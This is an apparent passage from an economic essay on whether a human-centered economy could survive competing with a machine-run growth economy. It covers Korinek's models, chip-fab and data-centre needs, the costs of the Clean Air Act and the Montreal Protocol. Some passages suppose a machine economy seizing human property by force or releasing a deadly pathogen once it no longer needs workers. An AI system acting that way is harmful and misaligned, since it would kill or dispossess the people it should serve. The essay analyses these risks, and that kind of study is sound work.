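Money isn't all that H needs. People and machines also compete for inputs that nobody can make more of, such as land. The economist Anton Korinek has modelled this competition. Korinek (2018), in *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus*, treated people and machines as two populations that both supply labour and both use up resources to maintain themselves and multiply. "Humans consume food and machines absorb electricity," Korinek explained in Darden School of Business' *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents*, but the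 economic function is the same. In the simplest version of the model, total output is

Y = T^α (A_h L_h + A_m L_m)^(1−α).

T is the fixed supply of land or energy, and α is the fraction of output that goes to its owners. L_h and L_m are the numbers of people and machines, and A_h and A_m are their productivities. Each population grows when its members receive more than they need for subsistence and shrinks when they receive less.

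With the same technology, the number of people an economy can support may depend heavily on who owns the land and machines. In a hypothetical example, landowners receive half of all output, and machines do ten times as much work as people for the same upkeep. If people own all the land and machines, land that once supported a million people can support about 2.8 million. They live mostly on rent, because wages have fallen to a tenth of subsistence. If machines own everything, wages settle at a twentieth of subsistence and the human population shrinks to zero.

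Working for the machines wouldn't save people in the second case. In AEI's interview *5 Quick Questions for Economist Anton Korinek on AI*, Korinek explained that comparative advantage lets both sides gain from trade but doesn't guarantee either of them enough to live on. *The AI Risk Spectrum* reports Barnett's rough estimate of a 33% chance that wages fall below subsistence within 20 years, and a 67% chance within a century.

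If machines keep getting more productive, Korinek found, human wages and human numbers both tend to zero unless at least one of these conditions holds:

1. People go on owning everything, and machines receive only their upkeep.
2. Machines have no use for any of the scarce inputs that go into the things people consume.
3. Machines depend on some product that requires human labour.

G's economy needs no human labour, so the third condition fails by definition. The second fails for farmland, because solar farms could use it. That leaves ownership, and H owns only half of the economy. H could still keep its land by refusing to sell, but it would have to resist good offers for a long time. *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy* (Korinek, 2018) lists greater patience as one way machines could accumulate resources within the law. Patience here means saving more and consuming less, so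 it gives G the same advantage that H's proportional cost does. Korinek's policy options include regular payments to cover people's subsistence and a "human reservation" of property with restricted rights. If the restrictions stopped people from selling their farmland, they could keep it however much G offered.

Scarce land also makes food more expensive than the formula for a fixed cost implies. In Korinek's equation, landowners receive the same fraction of output however large the economy gets, so rents grow as fast as output. If land earned 5% of world income and H kept half of the land for farming, H would give up rent worth 2.5% of world income every year, even though people ate no more than before. Higher yields per hectare or moving industry into space would reduce this loss. Unlike the bill for G's pollution, the rent H gives up can never bankrupt it.

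### Secure property and equal productivity

The algebra applies only if H keeps whatever it owns. Bostrom distinguished two ways of being outcompeted. A group can lose its resources and die out, or it can survive indefinitely with a shrinking share of the world's wealth. A 2% proportional cost alone leads only to the second, since H's wealth still grows at 29.4%. But Bostrom doubted that the slower side could stop a much richer rival from taking its property by force or by influencing the laws. If G could seize H's assets once it was three times as large, a head start of nineteen months would be enough with yearly doubling. Bostrom also expected alliances to shift during a war over resources, rather than the efficient side simply fighting everyone else, so some of the people in H might end up on the winning side with their safety guaranteed.

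H and G also earn the same return in these examples. A small difference in returns would matter more than a 2% cost. If H earned 29% while G earned 30%, H would shrink to 37% of G's size in a century even if it spent nothing on people. An early gap could also widen suddenly. In the model in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), each household's share of AI labour depends on its wealth when transformative AI arrives, and one parameter controls how strongly. If shares were proportional to wealth raised to the tenth power, for example, an owner who was 2% poorer at that moment would get 18% less AI labour.

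Shocks could help H, because protection against them can pay for itself as insurance, as helpfulness does in Lo and Zhao's model. Vaccines would protect only H's people, but backup power and guarded factories would protect its machines too. If G neglected such protection and lost half its wealth once every fifty years, its average growth rate would fall by about 1.4 percentage points, more than twice the growth H gives up by spending 2% of its income on people.

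## Chip factories and data centres: what machines need from their surroundings

G, the growth maximizer, can't completely ignore its surroundings, because its computers need suitable conditions and the factories that make them need much stricter ones. Christiano's remark that machines may be the more fragile side is easy to defend for chip making, which would fail in even the cleanest outdoor air on Earth. But H, the human-centered company, also owns chip factories and data centres and has to protect them as well as its people, so the fragility of machines doesn't cancel out H's disadvantage. It helps H only if G's own needs stop G from ruining things that people need, or if H can threaten something that G can't do without.

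### What a chip factory needs

A single speck of dust can ruin a chip, so chip makers print circuits on wafers, thin discs of silicon, in cleanrooms. An international standard grades these rooms by the number of particles in the air. A class N room may contain at most 10^N particles per cubic metre that are 0.1 micrometres across or larger, according to ASHRAE's engineering handbook chapter *Clean Spaces*. The instrument maker TSI gives class 3, or 1,000 particles, as typical for the main wafer-processing areas. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which prints the finest circuits, needs class 1, or ten particles. Air that just meets the WHO guideline for fine dust contains hundreds of millions of such particles per cubic metre. Cleanroom workers wear full-body suits to protect the chips from their skin and hair.

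Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes most of the world's advanced chips. It reports that in 2025 it used about 28.8 terawatt-hours of electricity, an average of 3.3 gigawatts, and about 150 million cubic metres of tap water, as much as about 1.4 million Taiwanese use at home in a year. Chip plants rinse wafers with ultrapure water, which contains almost no salts, microbes or dissolved gases. TSMC recycles 86% of the water from its manufacturing processes. The company could make more than 16 million 30-centimetre wafers a year in 2024, according to the Alliance for Water Stewardship's *AWS G 00038 TSMC Hsinchu Fab5 Fab12A Certification Report* (2025). At full capacity, each wafer would have taken about 1,600 kilowatt-hours and 8 cubic metres of tap water.

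These conditions are cheap to maintain compared with what the chips sell for. If TSMC pays about NT$4 (13 US cents) per kilowatt-hour, its electricity costs around 3% of its revenue. Air handling, cooling, water purification and other support systems use roughly half of a chip plant's electricity, so running them costs perhaps 1.5% of revenue, not counting the buildings and equipment. G and H both pay this, while only H has the similar expense of supporting its people, which took 2% of its income in the earlier examples.

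### Drought in Taiwan and a shortage of helium

In 2020 no typhoon made landfall in Taiwan, for the first time in 56 years, and by the following spring some reservoirs were below 5% of capacity. Interconnected Disaster Risks' *Taiwan drought* describes how authorities rationed water for over a million households and businesses. They told chip makers and other technology companies to cut their water use by up to 15% and stopped irrigating 74,000 hectares of rice. According to The Japan Times (2021), this was about a fifth of Taiwan's irrigated land, and the government paid the farmers for their lost income. Around the city of Taichung, non-industrial users had no water two days a week, according to the South China Morning Post's *Taiwan chip makers’ water supplies cut as drought threatens island’s reserves*.

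TSMC needed 156,000 tonnes of water a day, a third of what Taiwan's main science parks used, according to KrASIA's *Taiwan's chip industry under threat as drought turns critical*. It trucked in extra water and kept producing. Eco-Business' *Thirsty tech* reports that the company earmarked NT$800 million (US$28.6 million) during the drought, about 0.05% of its revenue that year. TSMC says it lost no production days to climate disasters between 2021 and 2025.

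So rice farmers lost their harvest in a drought that should have exposed how fragile chip making is. One reason is that chips earn far more from the same water. TSMC earned more than US$800 in revenue per cubic metre of tap water in 2025. A kilogram of rice takes roughly 2.5 cubic metres, including rain, so at a dollar a kilogram, a cubic metre earns about 40 cents. In AmCham Taiwan's *Water Shortage Threatens Taiwan's Tech Industry Development* (2021), one observer predicted that chip makers would get their water even if they had to import it from Korea or Malaysia.

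Officials, not the market, decided who got water, and an engineering professor told The Japan Times that the government kept its price too low. The deputy head of the water agency argued that the harvest would have been poor even with irrigation. No one starved, since Taiwan imports much of its food. But by 2023, rice farmers in the south were in their third year of being paid not to plant, according to Michigan Public (2023).

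Water may get scarcer for chip makers. *Climate change induced water stress and future semiconductor supply chain risk* (Lepawsky, 2024) projected that 40% of chip facilities would face high or extremely high water stress in 2030. *Water insecurity in semiconductor supply chains* (FIIA, 2026) warns that such risks are often hidden among a factory's suppliers. But a company as rich as TSMC can afford to avoid much of the risk. At 3.5 kilowatt-hours per cubic metre, replacing all its tap water with desalinated water would add less than 2% to its electricity use. In 2025 it signed new contracts for 136,000 cubic metres of desalinated water a day, a third of its current tap water use.

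Helium is harder to replace. Chip makers use it to cool EUV machines and etch wafers (Zafar, *Intel CEO Lip-Bu Tan Warned Helium Could Choke AI Chips in June*, 2026). Taiwan got nearly 88% of its rare-gas imports from Qatar in 2025, up from 46% four years earlier (Hsiao, *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch*, 2026). The Iran war then cut off about 30% of the world's helium (Marketplace, *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?*, 2026).

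Buyers soon found other suppliers. By July the United States was the leading source of helium and other noble gases for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, according to *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan* (Wang, 2026). Even so, the US Energy Department put helium on its list of critical materials in October. *U.S. classes helium as a critical material for semiconductors* (St. John, 2026) quotes an official who said helium could be a "single point of failure".

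A machine-centered economy would therefore have reason to protect gas plants and shipping lanes, but this would not protect people's air or food. Its self-interest protects people only where their needs overlap with those of its machines. Clean air is a partial overlap. TSMC lists dust storms and haze as a burden on the systems that draw air into its cleanrooms, but it responds with better filters and more careful choice of sites, neither of which cleans the air outside.

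### What data centres need

Finished chips are much less demanding. Industry guidelines recommend supplying servers with air at 18 to 27 °C, and many servers tolerate 35 °C. Cooling can still fail in weather more extreme than its designers planned for. In July 2022, when temperatures in London passed 40 °C for the first time, Google and Oracle had to shut down equipment there. The newest AI servers can be cooled with water at 45 °C. At 35 °C and 100% humidity, the theoretical limit of human survival, these servers could still shed their heat through ordinary radiators.

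Dirty air damages electronics more slowly. Sulphur gases from traffic and industry corrode the copper and silver on circuit boards, especially in humid air, and damp dust can cause short circuits. The usual guideline allows copper to corrode by no more than 30 nanometres a month. Exhaust from G's smelters could shorten the lives of G's own servers, but G could fit chemical filters or seal the servers in. In 2018, Microsoft sealed 855 servers in a steel tube full of dry nitrogen, which would suffocate a person within minutes, and sank it off Orkney. Six of them failed over two years, about an eighth of the failure rate on land, where eight of 135 failed. Microsoft suspected that the sealed servers lasted longer partly because there was no oxygen to corrode them and nobody to bump into them.

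Solar storms are a better example of a hazard that harms machines more than people. In 1859 the strongest storm on record gave telegraph operators electric shocks, but most people noticed only the auroras. A similar storm today could drive currents through long power lines and damage large transformers, which can take more than a year to replace. A weaker storm in March 1989 left six million people in Quebec without power for about nine hours. G could protect itself with its own generators and spare transformers. H would need them too, because its people now rely on electricity to pump water and keep food cold.

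### How much space each side has to protect

The asymmetry between people and machines is clearest in how much space needs protection. The world's data centres draw roughly 60 gigawatts on average. At one kilowatt per square metre of floor, which is modest for AI servers, they would all fit into 60 square kilometres, about the area of Manhattan. The world's cropland covers about 16 million square kilometres. That is about 2,000 square metres of fields for each person's 100 watts of food, compared with a tenth of a square metre of floor for 100 watts of computing.

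Powering those 100 watts with solar panels would take another ten square metres, but the panels keep working in air that would kill a person. Smoke and dust reduce their output, which gives G another small reason to keep the sky clear. Chip factories add more floor space, but their cleanest air can be confined to small volumes. Wafers travel in sealed boxes, and EUV machines print patterns on them in a vacuum.

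If G let the outside air deteriorate, it would need better filters for its data centres and factories. H would need the same filters, as well as shelter for its people and protection for its crops. Even at $50 per square metre, a low price for a greenhouse, covering all the world's cropland would cost $800 trillion, four times H's wealth in the earlier example. H could cover less land, since greenhouses yield more per hectare than open fields, but it would still have to protect an area thousands of times larger than G would.

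### Where robots would work best

Robots may also work best in different places from people. *Capability Thresholds and Manufacturing Topology* (Fang, Tao and Li, 2026) argues that companies now build factories where labour is cheap, will later build them near customers, and will finally build them where machines run best. The paper calls the benefit of such a site its Machine Climate Advantage. People are comfortable at 20 to 25 °C and 40 to 60% humidity. Most industrial robots tolerate −20 to 50 °C, but they last longer where the temperature is steady, the air has little dust and humidity is below 30%. Plenty of sunshine also helps, because solar energy can power them.

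The model calculates a robot's reliability at a site by multiplying its reliability under ideal conditions by a separate factor for each of these features, so several small drawbacks can combine into a large one. The best sites include the Atacama Desert, the Australian interior, inland Arabia and Iceland. But the main example is the area around Denver, a pleasant place to live, where Fang and colleagues estimate that precision parts would run 1.5 to 2 times as long between failures as on the humid US Gulf Coast. They conclude that what suits machines is largely unrelated to what suits people, rather than opposed to it.

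This is a conceptual paper, and Fang and colleagues describe their thresholds as order-of-magnitude estimates that still need testing. The Denver example doesn't fit their own criteria very well, since humidity there averages 30 to 45% and temperatures range from −15 to 38 °C. Very dry air also lets static electricity build up, which can destroy chips.

If the general idea is right, though, it is mildly good news for H, because a growth maximizer that prefers dry, sunny places would probably build solar farms in deserts before building them on farmland. At 10 watts per square metre, panels covering the Sahara's nine million square kilometres would yield about 90 terawatts, four and a half times what the world uses now. But if G's energy use doubled every 2.3 years, as wealth did in the earlier examples, it would grow from today's world total to 90 terawatts in about five years, and G would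 then have more reason to use farmland.

### How long machines will need people

For now, G needs people. TSMC employs more than 80,000 of them, and the companies that supply its machines and chemicals employ many more. When Covid outbreaks closed chip-packaging plants in Malaysia in 2021, carmakers on other continents had to stop production lines. If G released a deadly pathogen today, its data centres might run for a while, but the machines couldn't recover by themselves, in Lo and Zhao's terms, because nobody would be left to repair the power grid or make new chips.

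This dependence directly protects only the people whose work G needs, and G could house them in filtered buildings. It protects others indirectly, as long as the workers spend their wages. A rice farmer near TSMC's headquarters told The Japan Times that the company's engineers were important customers and that the farm wouldn't be in business without the science park. If robots replaced the engineers, the farm would lose those customers as well as its claim on the water.

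Fang and colleagues estimate when robots could take over in three industries. They expect electronics assembly to need only a small technical crew in 5 to 8 years, with people still doing about 6 of the 75 or so steps in building a phone. They put the turning point for aircraft factories at 10 to 15 years. They describe plants with no workers on site only for food processing, in 8 to 12 years for berries and leafy greens and 12 to 18 for meat and prepared meals. These estimates extrapolate from current trends, so the dates could come sooner if AI speeds up robotics research. They give no estimate for chip factories, where wafers already move automatically but people still install and repair the equipment.

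Reliability is one of the main obstacles to running a production line without people on site. If a line has 50 stations and each works in 99% of cycles, the whole line completes only 61% of cycles without a fault, and someone has to be there to fix the faults. If each station works in 99.99% of cycles, the line completes 99.5% without a fault, and people can deal with the remaining faults remotely.

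The benefit of doing without people also comes late in automation. Fang and colleagues point out that a factory that automates 70% of its tasks still needs break rooms, comfortable temperatures and a nearby town for the workers who do the rest. It can drop these only when robots can do nearly all the tasks, a threshold Fang and colleagues put at 90 to 98%, depending on the industry. G would therefore have to keep some places fit for people until its factories neared that threshold, and could then stop within a few years. H's bargaining position is strongest before then, while G's factories still need workers and those workers need breathable air outside.

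## The US Clean Air Act: what clean air has cost

When G, the growth maximizer, no longer needs breathable air, either H, the human-centered company, pays for it or a law makes the polluters pay. The United States has made polluters pay since 1970, and economists have studied the cost in unusual detail. Direct spending on air pollution control has stayed below 1% of national output. The largest estimate of the total loss, which also covers water pollution rules, is about 3%.

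### How the law works

The Clean Air Act of 1970 requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to limit the concentration of common pollutants in outdoor air. The six currently on the list are particles, ozone, sulfur dioxide, nitrogen dioxide, carbon monoxide and lead. In *Looking Back at 50 Years of the Clean Air Act*, Aldy, Auffhammer and colleagues (2020) explain that EPA must choose limits that protect public health with a margin of safety, and that the courts don't allow it to consider cost in setting them. EPA can consider cost only in some of the rules that put the limits into practice.

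1. Each state writes a plan for meeting the limits and sends it to EPA for approval. Counties where the air is too dirty are called nonattainment areas, and polluters there face stricter rules.
2. New cars and new industrial plants must meet national emission standards. The 1970 law demanded a 90% cut in emissions from new cars by 1975, but the government postponed the deadline into the 1980s.
3. Anyone who builds a large polluting plant in a nonattainment area must install the most effective controls whatever they cost. The owner must also offset the new emissions by reducing emissions from an existing source nearby.
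4. Since 1990, large polluters have needed an operating permit. For toxic pollutants such as benzene, existing plants have to match the cleanest 12% of plants in their industry.
5. Congress also capped sulfur dioxide from power plants in 1990, aiming to halve emissions from their 1980 level. Each plant received tradable allowances, so one that could cut its emissions cheaply could sell its spare allowances to one that couldn't.

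Sulfur trading cost less than conventional rules would have, but Legal Planet's *Taking A Data-Driven Tour of Air Pollution Law* (2022) notes that it saved less than economists had expected. Some power companies bought expensive scrubbers, which wash sulfur out of exhaust, when they could have burned low-sulfur coal. Companies in states that regulate electricity prices tend to favour large capital investments. A similar programme in Southern California cut participating firms' emissions by 20% compared with firms outside it, though some groups of residents gained more than others.

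According to Aldy and colleagues, US output nearly tripled between 1980 and 2019, while concentrations of the six pollutants fell by an average of 69%. Pollution per dollar of output therefore fell by almost 90%.

### Direct spending

EPA's 1997 report to Congress, *Benefits and Costs of the Clean Air Act, 1970 to 1990*, put the cost of compliance over those two decades at $523 billion in 1990 dollars. Annual spending stayed at $20 to 25 billion in most years while the economy grew, so its share of national output fell from two thirds of 1% in 1975 to one third of 1% in 1990. Spreading the cost of equipment over its working life gives a 1990 figure of $26 billion, or nearly 0.5% of output.

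These figures are less certain than they look, because EPA relied on surveys that asked companies how much less they would have spent without the law. A factory manager could answer that fairly easily in 1973, but by 1990 companies had spent years redesigning their plants, and it was hard to say what an unregulated factory would look like.

A second study, EPA's *Benefits and Costs of the Clean Air Act 1990-2020* (2011), covered the 1990 amendments. EPA projected that these would cost $65 billion in 2020 (in 2006 dollars), or about 0.4% of GDP after adjusting for inflation. Even if the older rules still cost the same share of GDP as in 1990, the total would be below 1%.

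The Census Bureau ran an annual survey of manufacturers' spending on pollution control from 1973 to 1994 and repeated it in 1999 and 2005. No comparable source exists, according to *The Impacts of Environmental Regulation on the U.S. Economy* (Ferris, Garbaccio and colleagues, 2017). In 2005, manufacturers reported $20.7 billion in running costs and $5.9 billion in new equipment for air, water and waste. Together these came to about 0.6% of the value of the goods they shipped. Germany spends roughly 2% of its GDP on environmental protection of every kind, but much of that goes to waste collection and sewage.

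The earlier examples assumed that cleaning up G's pollution would cost 2% of G's output. Judging by the US figures, cleaning up air pollution would cost 0.5 to 1%. At 1%, an H that started one ninth as large as G could pay for G's cleanup for 37 years instead of 18.5, but it would still eventually go broke.

The true share for G could be higher, because most of the US economy is services such as banking and healthcare, which produce little smoke. An economy of machines that build more machines would have proportionally more mines, smelters and chemical plants.

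### Lost output and lost wages

Money that goes into scrubbers can't go into new factories, so the economy may lose more than companies spend. Jorgenson and Wilcoxen (1990) estimated this loss in *Environmental Regulation and U.S. Economic Growth* by simulating the US economy with and without environmental rules. They divided business into 35 industries and used data from 1947 to 1985 to estimate how easily each could switch between fuels, materials, labour and equipment, because regulation costs less when switching is easier.

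In their simulation, environmental rules reduced output by 2.59% in the long run and slowed growth by 0.19 percentage points a year between 1973 and 1985. US growth had slowed by 1.2 points compared with the previous quarter-century, so the rules accounted for about a sixth of the slowdown. The car industry's output ended up 15% lower. These figures include the effects of water pollution rules but not the benefits of a cleaner environment. *The Economic Impact of the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990* (Jorgenson and Wilcoxen, 1993) estimates a further 0.6% loss of output from the amendments. EPA used the same model for air pollution rules alone and found that they lowered output in 1990 by 1%, or about $55 billion, which was twice their direct cost.

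A permanent loss of 2.59% would set an economy growing at 2.5% a year back by about a year. If wealth grew at 30% a year, as in the examples with H and G, the same loss would set H back by only about a month. But H might lose more than this if robots can build more robots. In models of this kind, the supply of workers limits long-run growth, so investing less makes the economy smaller without permanently slowing its growth. Robots that can build more robots remove that limit, so a permanent drain on investment slows growth permanently.

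Greenstone, List and Syverson (2012), in *The Effects of Environmental Regulation on the Competitiveness of U.S. Manufacturing*, measured the productivity loss in individual factories, using nearly 1.2 million yearly factory records from 1972 to 1993. When a county's air fails to meet a limit, the county enters nonattainment, and its heavy polluters face stricter rules while its cleaner factories mostly don't. Greenstone and colleagues compared how the two groups' productivity changed when counties moved in or out of nonattainment.

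Heavy polluters that stayed open produced 2.6% less from the same labour, capital and materials. The true loss was probably larger, because some of the hardest-hit factories closed and dropped out of the data. The data also recorded revenue rather than physical output, so factories that raised their prices appeared more productive than they were. Concrete plants, which also report how many cubic yards they sell, raised prices by 2.7% under stricter rules. Correcting for closures and price increases raised the estimated loss to 4.8%, or $21 billion a year in 2010 dollars. This was 8.8% of manufacturing profits, but only about 0.3% of GDP.

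The effect varied a lot between industries. Makers of organic chemicals lost about 17% of their productivity, while pulp and paper mills gained 2.5%.

H and G are like two factories in the same industry under different rules. If all of H's industry became 4.8% less productive and its growth rate fell in proportion, H would be 13% smaller than G after ten years. The damage could be greater, because a factory that gets less output from its materials still has to pay for all of them, so its profits fall by more than its output.

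Stricter rules also affect where companies build. Ferris and colleagues cite a study of four polluting industries. It found that counties that failed the ozone limit attracted 26 to 45% fewer new plants between 1967 and 1992. Some of those plants presumably opened in counties with looser rules, so the country lost fewer plants than the strict counties did. The finding still supports the earlier worry that G would move its smelters to avoid paying for pollution.

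Workers also bore part of the cost. Walker (2013), in *The Transitional Costs of Sectoral Reallocation*, followed people who worked in newly regulated factories after the 1990 amendments. Together they lost more than $5.4 billion in earnings, mostly because they spent time out of work or earned less in their next job. The average worker lost 20% of their earlier earnings, according to *Award-winning paper on the costs of environmental policy* (2016), a summary by IZA, the labour research institute that gave the study a prize. Walker considered these one-time losses small compared with the benefits of the amendments. A company staffed by robots would avoid such losses because robots earn no wages.

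### Forecasts and cleaner technology

Early forecasts overstated how many factories and jobs would be lost. In 1972, a government report predicted that environmental rules would close 200 to 300 factories by 1976 and eliminate 50,000 to 125,000 jobs. Ferris and colleagues report that the EPA later counted 118 closures between 1971 and 1977 that companies blamed on the rules, affecting about 21,900 workers. Many of these factories were already old and barely profitable.

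In *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (2000), Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson compared forecast and actual costs for 28 rules, including some on workplace safety. Regulators had overestimated the total cost of 14 and underestimated only three. But many of the rules also achieved less than regulators had expected, partly because some companies didn't comply. For EPA's rules, forecasts of the cost per tonne of pollution removed were too low about as often as they were too high, except that they were consistently too high for rules that used economic incentives, such as tradable permits.

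Sulfur allowances were much cheaper in the 1990s than most forecasters had expected. One reason, which had little to do with the Clean Air Act, was that rail freight had become cheaper after deregulation, so power plants in the Midwest could afford to bring in low-sulfur coal from Wyoming.

Cleaner technology accounts for most of the fall in pollution from US manufacturing. Shapiro and Walker (2018) found that factory pollution fell by 60% between 1990 and 2008 while output grew substantially. According to ExpertFile, a directory of academic experts, they explain the fall by manufacturers adopting cleaner production methods as regulation became stricter. Moving dirty industries abroad played a much smaller part.

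H would need this kind of progress to continue as long as industry kept growing. If output grows tenfold, pollution per unit of output has to fall by 90% just to keep the air as it is. The United States took about four decades to make a cut that large, and at 30% growth H would need one every 7.7 years.

Suppose pollution control costs 1% of output today and each further 90% cut adds one percentage point. After 23 years, output would be a thousand times larger and pollution control would cost 4% of it. Nobody knows whether the cost would rise that slowly. Removing the last traces of a pollutant from exhaust tends to be expensive, but replacing the dirty process can be cheap, as it was with leaded petrol. Solar-powered factories would avoid the pollution from burning fuel but would still produce dust and chemical fumes.

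### What remains when machines do the work

The EPA valued the benefits of the Clean Air Act between 1970 and 1990 at about $22 trillion, or 42 times the cost, with a range of roughly $6 trillion to $50 trillion. It estimated that without the law, 205,000 more Americans would have died early in 1990. For 2020, it projected that the 1990 amendments would prevent over 230,000 early deaths and produce benefits worth almost $2 trillion, about 30 times their cost.

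Aldy and colleagues don't think anyone can yet reliably compare the law's total costs and benefits. Critics object that EPA credited the law with every improvement since 1970, even though states such as California might have acted anyway. In EPA's scenario without the law, one American city has dirtier air than Delhi. Still, even if the benefits were only a tenth of EPA's central estimate, they would be four times the cost.

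Nearly all of these benefits depend on there being people to enjoy them.

| Benefit, 1970–1990 | EPA's central estimate, billions of 1990 dollars |
|---|---|
| Fewer early deaths | 17,971 |
| Less chronic bronchitis | 3,313 |
| Less harm to children's intelligence from lead | 399 |
| Fewer respiratory symptoms, less restricted activity and more productive workers | 182 |
| Less high blood pressure and fewer hospital stays | 155 |
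| Cleaner homes | 74 |
| Clearer views | 54 |
| Better harvests | 23 |
| Cost of the law | 523 |

Some of the health benefits also increase production. In a study of California farm workers, Graff Zivin and Neidell (2012) found that a fall in ozone of 10 parts per billion raised productivity by 5.5%. EDF, an environmental campaign group, cites a later study by Jorgenson and colleagues, which estimated that the Clean Air Act raised US output in 2010 by up to 1.5%. The modelling that found a loss of 1% in 1990 had left out the effects of workers' better health. In a country that depends on human labour, then, the gain in output alone may cover the cost of clean air.

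That argument fails for a company that uses only robots, because it would bear the costs and get none of the extra output. Clean air would still save G some cleaning and repairs, but even if G saved as much on cleaning as American households did, it would recover only 14% of the law's cost. The EPA didn't put a value on damage to materials. G would have had reason to want the law only if that damage had cost more than about 0.4% of output over those two decades, and G could often protect its equipment for less.

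The case for the law is almost as strong for H, because most of the benefit was unrelated to production. In 1990, the law cost about $127,000 per early death avoided, and EPA valued avoiding each one at $4.8 million. Even if H valued a life at a thirtieth of EPA's figure, the benefits would still exceed the cost.

EPA's figure for the value of a life comes largely from studies of the extra pay workers receive for dangerous jobs. If people lost their wages to AI and had little other income, they would be willing to pay less for clean air. Rules that easily pass a cost-benefit analysis today might then fail one based on that lower amount. The government of a human-centered economy could avoid this by setting the value of a life itself, but a government that relied on market values might let the air get worse as its citizens got poorer.

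### US rollbacks in 2025 and 2026

The US government has already stopped putting a dollar value on some of these benefits. When EPA issued a rule on new gas turbines in January 2026, it estimated the cost to industry but not the dollar value of the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone. The agency argued that its earlier figures had implied more certainty than the science supported.

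EPA has also tried to loosen the rules themselves. In 2024, under President Biden, it lowered the limit for fine particles from 12 to 9 micrograms per cubic metre. It estimated that the change would cost about $590 million in 2032 and bring net benefits of up to $46 billion. In November 2025, under President Trump, it asked a federal court to strike down the new limit. In February 2026, it repealed a recent tightening of mercury limits for coal plants, from which Trump had already exempted dozens of plants. It also withdrew its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health, which was the legal basis for federal climate rules on cars.

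None of these steps repealed the Clean Air Act. Because EPA isn't supposed to consider cost when it sets air quality limits, the new way of counting matters mainly for technology standards, where it can. If EPA had left out fine particles and ozone in 1997, removing lead would still have brought benefits worth $1.8 trillion, more than three times the cost of the whole law. But the United States has long since removed lead from petrol for cars. About 85% of the benefits that EPA projected for 2020 came from fewer deaths due to particles. If those deaths have no dollar value, a rule that mainly reduces particles looks like nearly pure cost, as it would to G.

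### China's campaign since 2013

China has cleaned up its air much faster than the United States did. In September 2013, its government published a five-year plan that required the region around Beijing to cut fine particle pollution by 25%. The government restricted new coal plants near the largest cities, made existing ones install better filters, and judged local officials partly on the results. Average fine particle pollution across the country fell by about 40% between 2013 and 2022, but was still more than five times the WHO guideline.

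Chinese government planners expected the first five years to require 1.7 trillion yuan of investment, or about 0.5% of GDP, which is close to what the United States spent. The economy kept growing at around 7% a year. The investment figure does not include hardships such as those in the winter of 2017, when officials in parts of northern China took away coal stoves before the gas supply was ready, leaving some homes and schools without heat.

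China's economy grew by about 70% between 2013 and 2022, while its pollution per unit of output fell by roughly 65%. At 30% annual growth, H would need to cut pollution per unit of output by 93% over the same length of time just to keep its air from getting worse.

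## The ozone layer and the Montreal Protocol

By the 1980s, the makers of fridges, spray cans and foam were on course to destroy most of the ozone layer. The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty, stopped them. Protecting the layer took nearly every government, because ozone-destroying chemicals spread around the world wherever they escape. Beijing's dirty air, by contrast, comes mostly from northern China, so one government could clean it up. The protocol is the clearest case of governments ending an industrial threat to a condition of life across the whole planet, and it cost far less than clean air has cost the United States.

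### How chlorine destroys ozone

Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms per molecule instead of two. Most of it is in the stratosphere, roughly 15 to 35 kilometres up. At sea-level pressure, the ozone would form a layer only three millimetres thick, but it absorbs most of the Sun's UV-B, the ultraviolet light that burns skin and damages DNA.

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are compounds of carbon, chlorine and fluorine. They don't burn and are barely toxic, which made them popular for refrigeration, spray cans, insulating foam and cleaning circuit boards. They are also stable enough to reach the stratosphere intact.

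1. Strong ultraviolet light there breaks up a CFC molecule and frees a chlorine atom.
2. The chlorine takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule: Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂.
3. The product meets a loose oxygen atom and gives up its own: ClO + O → Cl + O₂. The chlorine is free to start again.

One chlorine atom can destroy tens of thousands of ozone molecules before it ends up in a more stable compound. Over Antarctica, a ring of strong winds called the polar vortex traps extremely cold air, and clouds form in it, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that administers the treaty. Reactions on the cloud particles release chlorine from the stable compounds, and when sunlight returns in spring, much of the ozone disappears within weeks. Scientists discovered this ozone hole in 1985, and an expedition the next year linked it to CFCs, according to SciTechDaily.

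More ultraviolet light causes more skin cancer and cataracts. As a rough rule from experiments, each 10% increase in UV-B slows plant growth by about 3%.

### The world avoided

Newman and colleagues (2009) simulated a world without the treaty in *What would have happened to the ozone layer if chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) had not been regulated?* Their model linked atmospheric chemistry to winds and temperatures, and they assumed that production of ozone-destroying chemicals would grow by 3% a year. The simulated world had lost 17% of its 1980 ozone by 2020 and 67% by 2065. In the 2050s, the lower stratosphere over the tropics became cold enough for the kind of reactions that destroy ozone over Antarctica, and its ozone fell to almost nothing within about five years. By 2065, the summer sun in a city like Washington could burn skin in about five minutes.

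People could have survived this by covering up and staying indoors at midday, but crops couldn't. The model projected that sunburning ultraviolet light in northern summers would more than double by 2060. If the rule about plant growth held for an increase that large, harvests would fall by a fifth to a third.

Instead, governments have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat. NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2022), the official review by about 230 scientists, projects that ozone will return to its 1980 level around 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic. The next full assessment is due at the end of 2026. The 2026 ozone hole was the seventh largest since satellite monitoring began in 1979, but scientists attribute its size mainly to an unusually strong polar vortex. It would have been larger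 without the cuts in ozone-depleting substances, according to CIRES's *NOAA, NASA rank 2026 ozone hole among 10 largest on record* (2026).

Recovery is slow because some CFCs stay in the air for over a century. Since peaking around 2000, the level of ozone-destroying chemicals over Antarctica has fallen only about a third of the way back to what it was before the ozone hole, according to the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. If G, the growth maximizer, damaged the ozone layer, people would live with the consequences for decades after its last CFC factory closed.

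### What it cost

A 1997 study for the Canadian government estimated that replacing ozone-destroying chemicals worldwide between 1987 and 2060 would cost $235 billion, or about 0.75% of world output in 1997. Spread over the whole period, that is roughly 0.01% of output a year, compared with the 0.5 to 1% the United States has spent on controlling air pollution.

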